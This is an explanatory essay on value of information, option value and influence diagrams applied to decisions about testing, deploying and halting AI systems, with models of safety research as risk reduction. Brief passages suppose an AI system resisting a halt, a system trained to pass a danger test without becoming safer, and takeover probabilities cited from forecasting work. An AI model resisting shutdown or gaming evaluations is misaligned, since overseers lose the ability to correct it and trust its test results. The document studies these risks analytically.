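# The value of information and the option to wait in AI safety decisions

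## What information is worth to a decision to deploy or hold back

In decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, the value of information is how much better a person can expect a decision to turn out if they learn some fact before choosing. Statisticians and economists developed the idea in the mid-twentieth century for problems such as whether to accept a shipment of parts that may contain defects, or whether a clinic should switch to a new drug. It applies directly to AI safety because the companies that build advanced AI systems, and the governments that oversee them, have to decide whether to release a system before they know how dangerous it is.

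Safety research can help in two ways. Some of it makes a system or its use less dangerous whatever anyone then decides, which is called direct risk reduction. Other research helps people learn how dangerous the system is. This includes evaluations, which test what a system can do or how it behaves; interpretability, which studies a model's internal workings; and the study of warning signs, which are events short of catastrophe that are evidence of greater danger. Finding out that a system is dangerous does not make it safer, so the value of this second kind of research comes from the decisions it improves. People disagree about whether counting only the danger that research removes undervalues this second kind, and the dispute is hard to follow without a way to put a number on a better decision.

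Raiffa and Schlaifer gave such a method in full in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). Their analysis starts by listing the acts open to the decision-maker, the states the world might be in, and the experiments that might help to tell those states apart. The decision-maker then supplies probabilities for the states and for the results of each experiment, and a utility, a number for how good or bad each outcome would be. In "Information Value Theory" (1966), Ronald Howard argued that probabilities alone cannot show how much an uncertainty matters, because that also depends on what is at stake.

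### Deploying without a test

Suppose a developer must either deploy an AI system or hold it back, without knowing whether it is safe or dangerous. (A regulator deciding whether to permit the release faces the same kind of choice.) Deploying a safe system is worth +100, deploying a dangerous one is worth −1000, and holding back is worth 0. The chance that the system is dangerous is 5%. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, and the units are arbitrary.

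| | System is safe (95%) | System is dangerous (5%) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deploy | +100 | −1000 | 45 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected value of deploying is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1000 = 45, which is more than the 0 from holding back, so a developer who maximizes expected value deploys. Readers who find it reckless to take a 5% chance of a loss ten times the size of the gain probably think the loss is worse than −1000 or the danger is likelier than 5%, and they should change the numbers accordingly.

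How likely would danger have to be before holding back became the better choice? Write p for the chance of danger, B for the benefit of deploying a safe system and L for the loss from deploying a dangerous one. Deploying is worth (1 − p) × B − p × L, which falls to zero when

p = B / (B + L) = 100 / 1100 ≈ 9.1%.

This is the decision threshold, the probability of danger above which holding back is better than deploying. The lecture slides *Sequential Decisions* derive the same kind of threshold by comparing the losses from the two possible mistakes, each multiplied by its probability. Here the mistakes are holding back a safe system, which forgoes 100, and deploying a dangerous one, which loses 1000. If the two losses were equal, the threshold would be 50%. With the ten-to-one ratio it is 9.1%, and with a hundred-to-one ratio it would be about 1%. The threshold therefore depends on the stakes,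 and no standard level of confidence suits every release. Raiffa and Schlaifer complained that statisticians of their day treated the figures .05 and .95 with a "superstitious awe" instead of considering the loss from each kind of error.

Now let the developer learn the truth for certain before choosing. With probability 95% the news is that the system is safe, and the developer deploys it and gains 100. With probability 5% the news is that it is dangerous, and the developer holds it back and gets 0. Before the news arrives, then, the developer can expect 95. Choosing blind is worth 45, and the difference of 50 is the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI. In general,

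EVPI = E[max U(a, θ)] − max E[U(a, θ)],

where a is the act, θ is the true state of the world, U(a, θ) is the utility of doing a when θ is the case, E is the average over the possible states, and max picks the best act. In the left-hand term the decision-maker sees the state and then picks; in the right-hand term the decision-maker has to pick one act for all the states together.

Raiffa and Schlaifer also derive EVPI from opportunity loss, the difference between the payoff of the chosen act and the payoff of the act that would have been best given the truth. For a developer who deploys, this loss is zero if the system is safe and 1000 if it is dangerous, so the expected loss is again 0.05 × 1000 = 50. EVPI is therefore the expected opportunity loss of the act that looks best today. Here it comes entirely from the chance of learning that the system is dangerous, because a developer who was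 going to deploy anyway gains nothing in this calculation from learning that it is safe.

EVPI is the most that any research about the danger can be worth to this choice. A developer should refuse a study that costs 60 units, however good it is. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, applies the same limit to global catastrophic risks (GCRs) such as asteroid impacts and nuclear war, where the question is how much to spend on studying a risk before spending on reducing it. He draws the problem as a tree in which the decision about research comes first and the decision about the risk follows once the results are known. Analysts can also draw it as an influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show what affects what and what people know at each decision. But Barrett notes that EVPI does not show how valuable a particular piece of research will be. That also depends on how often the research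 gets the answer wrong.

### A test that sometimes errs

The sensitivity of a pass-or-fail test for danger is the share of dangerous systems that fail it, and its false-alarm rate is the share of safe systems that fail it. If the developer has a test with a sensitivity of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, then out of 1,000 systems like this one, 50 are dangerous and 30 of those fail. Of the 950 safe systems, 95 also fail. So 30 of the 125 systems that fail are dangerous, and failing the test raises the chance of danger from 5% to 24%. Of the 875 systems that pass, 20 are dangerous, so passing lowers the chance to 2.3%.

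A fail puts the developer well above the threshold of 9.1%. Deploying would now be worth 100 − 1100 × 0.24 = −164, so the developer holds back and gets 0. After a pass, deploying is worth about 74.9. Since a pass happens 87.5% of the time, the developer who runs the test and goes by the result can expect 0.875 × 74.9 ≈ 65.5. Without the test the figure was 45. The improvement of 20.5 is the expected value of sample information, or EVSI, "sample" being the statistician's word for any imperfect signal:

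EVSI = E[max E[U(a, θ) | z]] − max E[U(a, θ)],

where z is the result of the test. For each possible result one finds the best act given the revised probabilities, then averages over the results.

There is a quicker way to get the number, and it shows better where the value comes from. Write s for sensitivity and f for the false-alarm rate. When the developer would otherwise deploy, and would hold back after a fail,

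EVSI = p × s × L − (1 − p) × f × B = 30 − 9.5 = 20.5.

The test stops a dangerous deployment 3% of the time, which saves 30 units on average. It also stops a safe one 9.5% of the time, which forgoes 9.5 units on average. Most fails are false alarms, since 95 of every 125 flagged systems are harmless. With these stakes, it would still be a mistake for a developer to ignore a fail because its internal team had looked into the last few and found nothing wrong. Deploying a flagged system carries a 24% chance of losing 1000 units, which is far too high to accept for a gain of 100.

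After the test, 29.5 of the original 50 units of expected opportunity loss remain, 20 from missed dangers and 9.5 from false alarms. Raiffa and Schlaifer prove that it is never worth increasing spending on testing by more than this remaining loss, so any further improvement on this test is worth at most 29.5 units. They also define the net gain of a test as its EVSI minus its expected cost. This test would be worth running at a cost of 15 units in staff time and delay, for a net gain of 5.5, but not at a cost of 25.

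Suppose the developer can repeat the test and the errors of each run are independent. After one pass, the chance of danger is 2.3% and another run is worth about 3.9 units, because a fail would raise the chance to 12.3% and the developer would hold back. After two passes, the chance is about 1% and a third run is worth nothing, since even a fail would leave it below the threshold. *Sequential Decisions* gives the general pattern, which is to test until the probability of danger is high enough or low enough to decide. The idea goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s. These figures depend on the errors being independent. If a dangerous system passed because the test has a blind spot, it will pass again, so the second pass gives no further reassurance.

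### A test that cannot change the choice

A weaker test, with a sensitivity of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, would flag 15 of the 50 dangerous systems and 190 of the 950 safe ones in a group of 1,000. A fail would then raise the chance of danger to 15 in 205, or 7.3%, and a pass would lower it to 4.4%. Both figures are below 9.1%, so the developer would deploy whatever the result, as they would have without the test, and the EVSI is zero.

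The weak test does produce evidence. A fail raises the chance of danger by nearly half, and someone who studied AI systems for a living might find that interesting. It just isn't enough to make holding back the better choice. A developer who held back after every fail, out of a feeling that one ought to respect test results, would do worse than a developer who had never run the test. The quick formula gives 15 − 19 = −4, since the false alarms would cost more than the catches saved. (This is why the formula holds only when a fail really does justify holding back; otherwise the value is zero.)

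Information has value only if some result would change the choice. With two acts and two results, a test has value to a developer who would otherwise deploy only when the ratio of its sensitivity to its false-alarm rate exceeds (1 − p) × B / (p × L), which is 95 / 50 = 1.9 in this example. The strong test has a ratio of 6 and the weak one a ratio of 1.5, so only the strong test has value to this developer.

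The same test can be worth a lot or nothing, depending on how likely the danger seemed beforehand. With the payoffs unchanged and the strong test (60% and 10%) in use:

| Chance of danger before the test | Best choice without the test | EVPI | Chance after a fail | Chance after a pass | EVSI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | Deploy | 10 | 5.7% | 0.4% | 0 |
| 5% | Deploy | 50 | 24% | 2.3% | 20.5 |
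| 9.1% | Either | 90.9 | 37.5% | 4.3% | 45.5 |
| 15% | Hold back | 85 | 51% | 7.3% | 16.5 |
| 20% | Hold back | 80 | 60% | 10% | 0 |

If the starting chance of danger is 1%, the developer would deploy even after a fail. At 20%, they would hold back even after a pass, because a pass leaves a 10% chance of danger, slightly over the threshold. The test is worth most when the developer is indifferent between deploying and holding back, and it is worth nothing if the starting chance is outside a band from about 1.6% to 18.4%. The EVPI is still 80 at 20%, so the uncertainty still matters there, but the developer needs a more accurate test to reduce it enough to change the decision. Raiffa and Schlaifer argue more generally that when a decision-maker can take only one sample, or when each round of sampling has a substantial fixed cost, whether to sample at all depends critically on the starting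 probabilities, and the decision-maker must state them as accurately as possible. This is a difficulty for AI, where informed people may start from very different probabilities. Two of them can agree about everything a test does and still rationally disagree about whether to run it.

They can also disagree about the stakes. If a developer bears only 300 of the 1000 units of harm and other people bear the rest, the developer's threshold is 100 / 400 = 25%. A fail on the strong test raises the chance of danger only to 24%, so the developer would deploy regardless and the test is worth nothing to them. A regulator who counts the full 1000 still values it at 20.5. This gives the regulator a reason to require a test that the developer would not pay for, but only if the regulator or a rule can also influence what happens after a fail.

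### Why free information cannot hurt, and the conditions on that

In each of these cases, the test had zero or positive value, provided that the developer used it sensibly. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this holds generally, and Skyrms sets out the proof in *The Value of Knowledge*. Someone who decides now averages each act's value over the possible test results and then picks the best act. Someone who waits picks the best act for each result and then averages. The second average is never lower than the first. In the strong-test example, deploying contributes −20.5 to the total from the cases where the test fails and +65.5 from the cases where it passes. Deciding now means choosing between deploying in both cases, for a total of 45, and holding back, for a total of 0. Waiting lets the developer hold back if the test fails and deploy if it passes, for a total of 65.5. If one act is best whatever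 the result, the two procedures give the same total.

Frank Ramsey sketched this argument before Good, in an unpublished note in the 1920s. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) finds an early version of it in a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.

Skyrms lists several conditions that the proof needs. Running the test must not itself change the state of the world in a way that matters. He illustrates this with an old film gag in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, checks it by lighting it. An AI evaluation would break this condition if the system did real harm during testing. The decision-maker must also revise their probabilities correctly in light of the result, choose the act that is best on the revised probabilities, and be certain beforehand that they will do both. Skyrms's counterexample is a compulsive loser who reads the evidence perfectly and then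 picks the worst act available. A more ordinary failure would be a company that has already promised its customers a launch date and will release the system even if it fails the test, so that the strong test is worth no more to the company than the weak one.

Good's result relies on parts of decision theory that some philosophers reject. Skyrms shows that it fails in evidential decision theory, which judges an act partly by what it indicates about the world, as well as by what it causes. People who follow that theory may refuse free information because of what they would go on to do. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the result also fails for people with imprecise probabilities, who would say "somewhere between 1% and 20%" and not narrow it further, at least under existing theories of how such people should choose. This second exception has some bearing on AI, since a range may be the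 most that an honest developer can offer. Precise probabilities are still a convenient starting point because they give definite answers, and the table above shows how the value of a test changes across a range of starting probabilities.

The calculations also require the cost of a test and the harm from a bad release to be in the same units, so that one can be subtracted from the other. Raiffa and Schlaifer thought that this was often possible without money, and gave the case of a clinic director who measures both the benefits of a new drug and the cost of further trials in numbers of patients cured. For catastrophes the conversion is much harder. Published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe run from $10 billion to infinity, according to Barrett, who therefore drops the common scale and compares options by how much risk they remove per unit of cost. Oddly, this measure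 can give cheap research a positive value even when the best option is the same before and after it. This happens because the measure is a ratio. Research that doesn't change the decision doesn't improve the expected outcome.

### When the choice cannot be taken back

So far the developer has always learned the truth before acting, and this order matters because some acts cannot be undone. Suppose the truth about the system will come out a year after release. If the developer can then withdraw a dangerous system before it has done any harm, the news is worth the same 50 units as it would have been before release. If the release is irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo it after bad news arrives, or only with great difficulty, the news is worth nothing because it can no longer change any choice. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, is an example, because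 anyone may already have made a copy. If a withdrawal would avert only part of the loss, the news is worth that share of the 50 units, so a recall that prevents half the damage makes it worth 25. A developer who holds back for the year keeps both choices open, and the extra value of keeping a choice open until people know more is called option value. Waiting also has drawbacks, so in this example it is better to wait for the truth before an irreversible release only if the year's delay loses less than 50 units.

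## Drawing research, testing and deployment as a chain of decisions

Most developers make several decisions in sequence, though one who publishes a model's weights gets only one choice. They decide what research to do, then whether to release the system, and then, if something looks wrong, whether to keep it running. A test before release may be worth less if the developer can still halt the system afterwards, so anyone valuing the test has to consider these later decisions as well as the release decision.

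Influence diagrams, which Ronald Howard and James Matheson developed in the 1970s, are a way to draw a chain of decisions. In *Influence Diagrams*, reprinted in 2005, they complained that mathematical notation is a poor way to communicate with people who have no training in it, which is most people. The usual alternative was a decision tree, which needs a separate branch for every combination of choices and events. An influence diagram has one node for each choice or event, so it stays small enough to discuss.

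Decision nodes, usually squares, are the choices the decision-maker controls. Chance nodes, usually circles, are uncertain facts and events. Utility nodes, usually diamonds, hold the payoffs, and if there are several the analyst adds them up. An arrow's meaning depends on the node it points to, as Lauritzen and Nilsson explain in *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* (2001). An arrow into a chance node means that the probabilities there depend on the node at the arrow's tail, and an arrow into a utility node means that the payoff does. An arrow into a decision node, called an information arrow, means that the decision-maker will know the value of the node at its tail before choosing.

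Arrows between chance nodes do not have to run from cause to effect, but in a diagram about decisions it is safer if they do. In *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, the decision analyst Ross Shachter gives the example of a petrol tank and its gauge. A diagram with an arrow from the gauge to the tank can get all the probabilities right, but anyone who used it to plan a journey would conclude that pushing the needle up fills the tank. An AI company would make the same mistake if it trained its system to pass a danger test without making the system any less dangerous.

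Analysts usually assume "no forgetting", which means that at each decision the decision-maker remembers every earlier choice and everything they had observed when they made it. They often leave out the information arrows this implies so that the diagram stays readable.

In one of Howard and Matheson's examples, which is close to the AI case, a regulator has to ban, restrict or permit a chemical that may cause cancer. *Influence Diagrams, their Evaluation and their Applications* (Witte, Lucchese and Vinkhuijzen, 2015) uses this example to show how to value information with a diagram. The value of perfect information is the gain in expected utility from adding an information arrow from the chemical's true danger to the regulator's decision. The value of a laboratory test is the gain over the original diagram when a node for the test, with error rates supplied by a chemist, replaces that arrow.

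### The developer's diagram

The developer in the previous section, who faced a 5% chance that the system was dangerous, needs eight nodes to diagram the whole chain.

| Node | Kind | Arrows into it come from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Danger: safe or dangerous | Chance | None |
| Research: run the test or not | Decision | None |
| Test result: pass, fail or none | Chance | Danger, Research |
| Release: deploy or hold back | Decision | Research, Test result |
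| Warning sign: yes or no | Chance | Danger, Release |
| Halt: continue or halt | Decision | Research, Test result, Release, Warning sign |
| Payoff | Utility | Danger, Release, Halt |
| Cost of research | Utility | Research |

Danger has no arrow to any decision, because the developer never sees it directly. It affects the test result and the warning sign, which do have arrows to the decisions. Tests can also do harm, and a diagram can show this. In one of Shachter's examples, a patient with a suspected brain infection can have a biopsy before deciding on a drug with serious side effects. The biopsy removes brain tissue, so its node has one arrow towards what she will know and another towards her quality of life.

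The missing arrows matter as much as the ones in the table. Shachter recalls that for years the standard model of bidding for contracts lacked an arrow it needed. It assumed that a company that knew its own bid could learn nothing more about the contract's worth from its competitors' bids. Oil companies lost many millions of dollars on leases in the Gulf of Mexico before three analysts found the error. The table above has no arrow between the test result and the warning sign, which implies that among dangerous systems, those that fail the test are no more likely to give a warning later than those that pass. This assumption may well be false, and the value of the test depends on it.

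### Solving the diagram from the end

Suppose that half of dangerous deployed systems give a warning in time to halt them, and that safe systems never give one. Suppose also that the benefits and harms both come after the decision to continue or halt, so halting is worth 0, the same as holding back. The payoffs and the strong test (60% and 10%) are the same as in the previous section.

The developer has to start with the last decision, because the value of deploying depends on what happens afterwards. *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (Shachter, 1986) turns this into a general procedure that works directly on the diagram, without building a decision tree. The procedure removes nodes one at a time until only a payoff is left. It averages over chance nodes that nobody will observe before the last decision, replaces the last decision with the best choice for each thing the decision-maker might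 know, and deletes any node that no longer affects anything.

Danger is the first node to remove here, but it has arrows to the test result and the warning sign, so the procedure reverses those arrows by Bayes' rule. "60% of dangerous systems fail" becomes "24% of the systems that fail are dangerous". Once Danger is gone, the payoff depends only on things that the developer can see. Out of 1,000 systems like this one, all of them deployed, the last decision looks like this:

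| What the developer knows | Systems | Chance of danger | Value of continuing | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No test, warning | 25 | 100% | −1000 | Halt |
| No test, no warning | 975 | 2.6% | 71.8 | Continue |
| Pass, warning | 10 | 100% | −1000 | Halt |
| Pass, no warning | 865 | 1.2% | 87.3 | Continue |
| Fail, warning | 15 | 100% | −1000 | Halt |
| Fail, no warning | 110 | 13.6% | −50 | Halt |

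In the last row, a developer who deployed a system that had failed its test should halt it even if no warning has come. Half of dangerous systems never give a warning, so the chance of danger is still 13.6%, above the 9.1% threshold.

Now consider the release decision again. Without a test, 97.5% of systems give no warning, and these are worth 71.8 on average, so deploying is worth 70. It was worth 45 in the previous section, where the developer could not halt the system. After a pass, deploying is worth 86.3. After a fail it is worth nothing, because the developer would halt the system whatever happened and might as well not deploy it. Since 87.5% of systems pass, a developer who runs the test can expect 0.875 × 86.3 = 75.5.

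The test now adds less value because a later halt would stop some of the same systems. Of the 50 dangerous systems in every 1,000, the test catches 30, but 15 of those would have given a warning anyway. The saving from catching dangerous systems therefore falls from 30 units to 15, while the loss from false alarms stays at 9.5, so the test adds 5.5 units instead of 20.5. A test costing 15 units was worth running before but no longer is.

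Having a test also reduces the value of the chance to halt, which is worth 25 units to a developer with no test and 10 to a developer with one. A funder who valued the test and the chance to halt separately and added the results would get 45.5 units, but together they are worth 30.5. If more than about 68% of dangerous systems gave a timely warning, the test would be worth nothing, because the developer would deploy even if the system failed the test and rely on the warning.

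These figures depend on there being no arrow between the test result and the warning sign. If the 25 systems that give a warning are all among the 30 that the test would have flagged, the test adds nothing. If instead the warnings come from all 20 dangerous systems that the test misses and only 5 that it flags, the test adds 15.5. So a developer who expects to rely on monitoring after release should look for tests that catch what monitoring would miss.

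The example also assumes that a halt works, but an AI system might resist one. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, uses influence diagrams to study shutdown and shows that a system cannot harm its overseer if it is obedient and cautious and the overseer is vigilant. If any of these conditions fails, a warning is worth much less.

### Research that reaches only the danger

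Some research changes the chance of danger itself, which an analyst can draw as an arrow from Research to Danger. Suppose a new training method would lower that chance from 5% to 4%. The developer would deploy either way, but with the later halt available, the method raises the value of deploying from 70 to 76.

Now suppose that the same project also produces the 60% test. The developer can then expect 78.4, a gain of 8.4. An analyst whose diagram has an arrow from Research to Danger, but no arrow from a test result to the later decisions, would still calculate a gain of 6. This leaves out the 2.4 that the test adds once the danger has fallen to 4%. The analyst would undercount by more if nobody could halt the system after release, because the whole project would then be worth 25.4 and the analyst would count only 11.

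If a project only produces a test, this diagram shows the cost of the research but no benefit, so the project would look like a waste of money however good the test was. The developer in the diagram can take account of having done the research, for example by deploying a system that would have been too dangerous without it, but cannot respond to what the research found.

### Telling from the graph whether an observation can matter

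Often nobody has reliable numbers, so it would be useful to tell from the arrows alone whether an observation could be worth anything. There is a simple check for this when there is only one decision. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online to help students' test results. The number of graduate students in the class is worth knowing because it affects attendance. The lecturer knows the reviews of their latest paper, but these make no difference to the students. Knowing which students will be ill would help, but the lecturer can't know that in advance.

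The check needs an idea called d-separation. Ignore the direction of the arrows and trace every path from the observation to a payoff that the decision can affect. If every path is blocked, the observation says nothing more about that payoff. There are two ways to block a path:

- The decision-maker already knows the value of a node on the path, and the two arrows on the path do not both point into that node. Someone who knows today's share price learns nothing more about tomorrow's from yesterday's, in Shachter's simplest model.
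- Two arrows on the path both point into a node, and the decision-maker knows neither its value nor the value of anything downstream of it. Shachter's example is a guest who starts to sneeze at a friend's house. A cold and a cat allergy have nothing to do with each other until the guest sneezes. After that, ruling out one makes the other more likely.

With several decisions, the analyst checks the information arrows one by one. They delete an arrow if every path from the observation to the payoffs downstream of the decision it points to is blocked, given the choice made there and everything else the decision-maker knows at that point. Deleting one arrow can make another useless, so they repeat the check until no more can be deleted. Nilsson and Lauritzen proved in 2000 that the order of deletion doesn't affect the result and that a deleted arrow has no value, whatever the probabilities and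 payoffs are. They left open whether the method finds every such arrow.

It does, as van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt proved in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022). For any arrow that survives, there are some probabilities and payoffs that would give the observation a positive value. Their theorem has conditions:

- The diagram must be soluble, which means that one can always choose the best rule for a decision without knowing what rules the decision-maker followed earlier. No forgetting guarantees this, though some forgetful decision-makers satisfy it too.
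- The observation must be a chance node that the decision in question cannot affect. It cannot be one of the decision-maker's own past choices, because the deletion method sometimes keeps an arrow from a past choice that is worth nothing. A planner who fixes the earlier choice in advance has no need to look it up.

The hard part of the proof was that a later decision can make up for ignorance at an earlier one. With one decision, the observation can simply be a coin flip, with a reward of 1 for matching it, since a guess earns only 0.5 on average. If somebody who has seen the coin chooses later, the first person's ignorance may not reduce the reward. Van Merwijk and his co-authors therefore designed rewards that make the second person's choice reveal the first person's. The first choice determines which one of several hidden digits the second person sees. The second person is rewarded for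 correctly naming a position and its digit, and can be sure of being right only by choosing the position they were shown. The first person is then rewarded only if that position matches the coin.

In a simple example, a safety team reads a test result and writes a recommendation. Executives see both and decide whether to release. The payoff depends on the danger and on the executives' choice. The recommendation adds no information to the result, so the arrow from the recommendation to the executives can be removed. The team's choice then affects no payoff, so the arrow from the result to the team can be removed too. The arrow from the result to the executives stays, because the result is evidence about a danger they cannot see. In this diagram, letting the safety team read the result is therefore worth nothing, whatever the error rates and the stakes.

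This is wrong about real safety teams. Executives may not have the time or skill to make sense of a raw result, and a safety team may use the result to fix the system. An analyst who thinks so has to draw the diagram differently, and having to specify the changes is useful.

A surviving arrow shows only that an observation could have value. The weak test in the previous section was worth nothing to the developer, even though it has the same diagram as the strong one.

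### Decision-makers who forget, or who disagree

The no-forgetting assumption is reasonable for one careful person over a few months. It is less reasonable for a company, where the people who monitor a system after release may never have seen its test results. In the earlier example, the company will keep to its launch date even if the system fails its test. If the monitoring staff know about the failure, they will halt the system anyway, and the chain is still worth 75.5. If they don't know, they will let the system run until a warning comes, and the chain is worth only 70. Telling them the result is therefore worth 5.5, the full value of the test. But if the release team always holds back systems that fail, telling the monitoring staff is worth nothing, because every system they see has passed.

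Lauritzen and Nilsson drop the assumption that decision-makers remember everything, and draw an arrow into a decision only from information available when it is made. Their example is a farmer who sells a pig after four months. A vet tests the pig for a disease each month, and the farmer can pay for an injection after each test. A farmer who keeps records can use the whole history, while one who keeps none has only the latest test result. Finding the best set of rules for forgetful or divided decision-makers is too slow in general, so Lauritzen and Nilsson improve one rule at a time, holding the others fixed, until no single change helps.

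Improving one side's decisions at a time can stop too early. Suppose the executives in the safety team example see only the team's recommendation. If the team always recommends release, the executives have no reason to use the recommendation, and if they ignore it, the team has no reason to write anything more careful. Neither side can do better by changing alone. With the original numbers and no later halt, the value stays at 45, while an honest recommendation that the executives followed would be worth 65.5.

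This diagram is also not soluble. What "release" means to the executives depends on the rule the team followed in writing it, so the 2022 theorem does not apply. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, give a minimal example in which one person sees how a coin landed and another, who sees only the first person's choice, is paid for naming the correct side. Seeing that choice raises the best expected payoff from 0.5 to 1. They prove that one condition of the strongest existing test for worthless observations is necessary, but leave open whether its other conditions are. For companies that split the work in this way, no method has yet been proven to find every worthless observation from the graph alone.

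The problem gets worse when people want different things. Shachter considers a health service deciding whether to offer a screening test. Treatment is a decision for the patient but a chance node for the health service, because somebody else will choose. A foundation that pays for AI evaluations is in the same position, so it should draw the company's release decision as a chance node. If it thinks the company would act on a fail only half the time and otherwise ignore the result, the test adds 2.75 instead of 5.5.

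This works as long as the foundation can put a probability on what the company will do. If each side chooses in response to the other, there is no single total to maximize. Witte and his co-authors describe diagrams, due to Koller and Milch, in which every decision and every payoff belongs to a particular player. The solution is a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. There may be several such sets, and the players may disagree about which is best. Van Merwijk and his co-authors left diagrams with several players to future work, so their criterion does not cover two companies each deciding whether to release before the other.

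## The case for counting safety research as protection that lowers risk

Much of this analysis may be unnecessary. Some people value safety research almost entirely for how much it directly reduces risk. On their view, it produces knowledge about how to build and run AI systems safely, every later system benefits from that knowledge, and the research's value lies in the catastrophes it prevents. Nobody has to interpret a test result, pass it to the right team or halt anything, because the systems are less dangerous to begin with.

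The training method in the previous section, which lowers the chance of danger from 5% to 4%, is worth 11 units to a developer who has no test and cannot halt the system later. For a developer who would deploy with or without the method, its value is always the fall in the chance of danger multiplied by B + L, which here is 0.01 × 1100.

The strong test was worth 20.5 to the same developer, but only if the developer held back every system that failed. A developer who acts on half of the fails gets 10.25 from the test, which is less than the training method gives. The method may also keep working. If the next system is more capable and has a 9% chance of danger, removing a fifth of that danger, as before, is worth 19.8 units. (The developer could run the test again too, but would have to pay for it again and act on the result again.)

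In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) prices protection this way for a whole economy. The value people place on their own lives implies that each would pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger from AI comes within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year on reducing it. In most of the cases Jones considers, spending at least 1% is justified even if future generations count for nothing. This argument holds even if nobody learns anything from the spending, but it depends on an estimate of how much the spending reduces the danger.

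### A stock of safety knowledge

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) builds such an estimate into a model of a frontier AI company. The company divides its compute (chips and data centres) among customers, capability research and safety research. Compute doubles every six months. Capability starts at 0, with an AI that can fully automate software engineering, and ends at 1, with an AI that outdoes the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work. If nobody slows the company down, it goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months.

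The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and its hazard is the chance per month that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. Part of the hazard comes from operating a model, and it adds up for as long as the model is in use. The rest comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. This second part depends on how far capability rises and not on how long the rise takes. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which scales down both parts:

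hazard = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S).

Here h is the monthly hazard of operating the current model without protection, k is the hazard of each unit of capability gained, and pace is the number of units gained per month. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard of the current model and every later model. The probability of catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the sum of the monthly hazards. If H is 1.386, the probability is 75%.

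In this model, spreading the same advance over more months leaves the hazard of advancing unchanged and raises the hazard of operating, so going slowly does not in itself lower risk. Gan considers a rule that cuts capability research from half of the company's compute to 7.7%, which delays the final system by a year. If safety research produced no knowledge, this rule would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A year's pause at the start, however, lowers the probability by 4.7 points even if the research is useless, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the company then passes through the dangerous levels faster. That result assumes that rapid catching up is no more dangerous, step for step, than steady progress.

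### Where the yield of research comes from

Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. Gan infers a figure from two probabilities in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the course of AI. The paper's example supposes a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover during the 18 months at full speed, falling to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it.

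Gan represents that regime as a 12-month pause at the start, during which the company's compute stays constant and 5% of it still goes to safety research. The calculation then works backwards from the probabilities. A 75% chance corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386, and a 40% chance to 0.511. The year of waiting with the first, fairly harmless model accounts for 0.018 of the 0.511. So the knowledge gained in that year has to reduce the later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, or 36% of its original level, which means each month of research has to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. At that rate, reducing a 5% risk to 4% would take a little over two and a half months.

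The 8.3% therefore rests on judgments, not measurement. The AI Futures Project offers its numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI will advance and how hard it will be to align. Gan also assumes that the regime amounts to a pause. The result is sensitive to these guesses. If the regime left a 60% chance of catastrophe instead of 40%, the same calculation would give a yield of 3.6% a month, less than half as much.

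Others also put the starting risk much lower. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. Rerunning the model at 25%, 10% and 5% leaves its main results about productivity unchanged. But each rerun keeps the pause's proportional cut in hazard the same and tightens the cap on hazard to match, so the reruns are weak evidence of whether research is as productive as the original guesses imply.

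### What a month's pause is worth

With a yield in hand, Gan can value a month of delay. The benefit is the knowledge gained in the month times the hazard still ahead, since the knowledge protects everything that comes later. The cost is the hazard of operating the current model for another month. At the start the sum is

0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117,

where 0.086 is the 8.3% yield expressed as an addition to S. A single month's pause would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%.

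Later months of the pause are worth less. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of the 18, when capability rises fastest. At month 15.9, another month's pause is worth nothing, because by then the current model is very dangerous to operate and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. After that, pausing longer does harm. If the company moves its capability researchers' compute into safety, it learns 2.16 times as fast, the first month is worth 0.255, and pausing helps until month 16.7. If it gives all its compute to customers, it still learns something from watching its models in use, but pausing stops helping at month 14.8.

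Gan's model gives the most persuasive case for treating research as protection. A year's pause at the start, with the freed compute going to safety research, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, and no later start does better. This result depends on knowledge about weak models remaining useful for strong ones. When Gan instead assumes that half the knowledge is lost along the way and that research on the strongest models is three times as productive, the best time to start the pause moves to month 9.2. The chance of catastrophe is then 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. If only one of the two changes holds, waiting gains almost nothing. The later pause is closer to the advice of Bostrom (2026), who for many settings favours moving quickly and pausing briefly before full deployment.

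### How long to wait, and for what

Gan credits the trade-off between learning and exposure partly to a simpler 2021 model by Damon Binder, which shows the logic more clearly. Binder considers a single decision to build a superintelligent system. If the system is aligned with human aims, it protects humanity from all other threats, and if it is not, humanity goes extinct. Waiting makes the system safer but leaves humanity exposed in the meantime to dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

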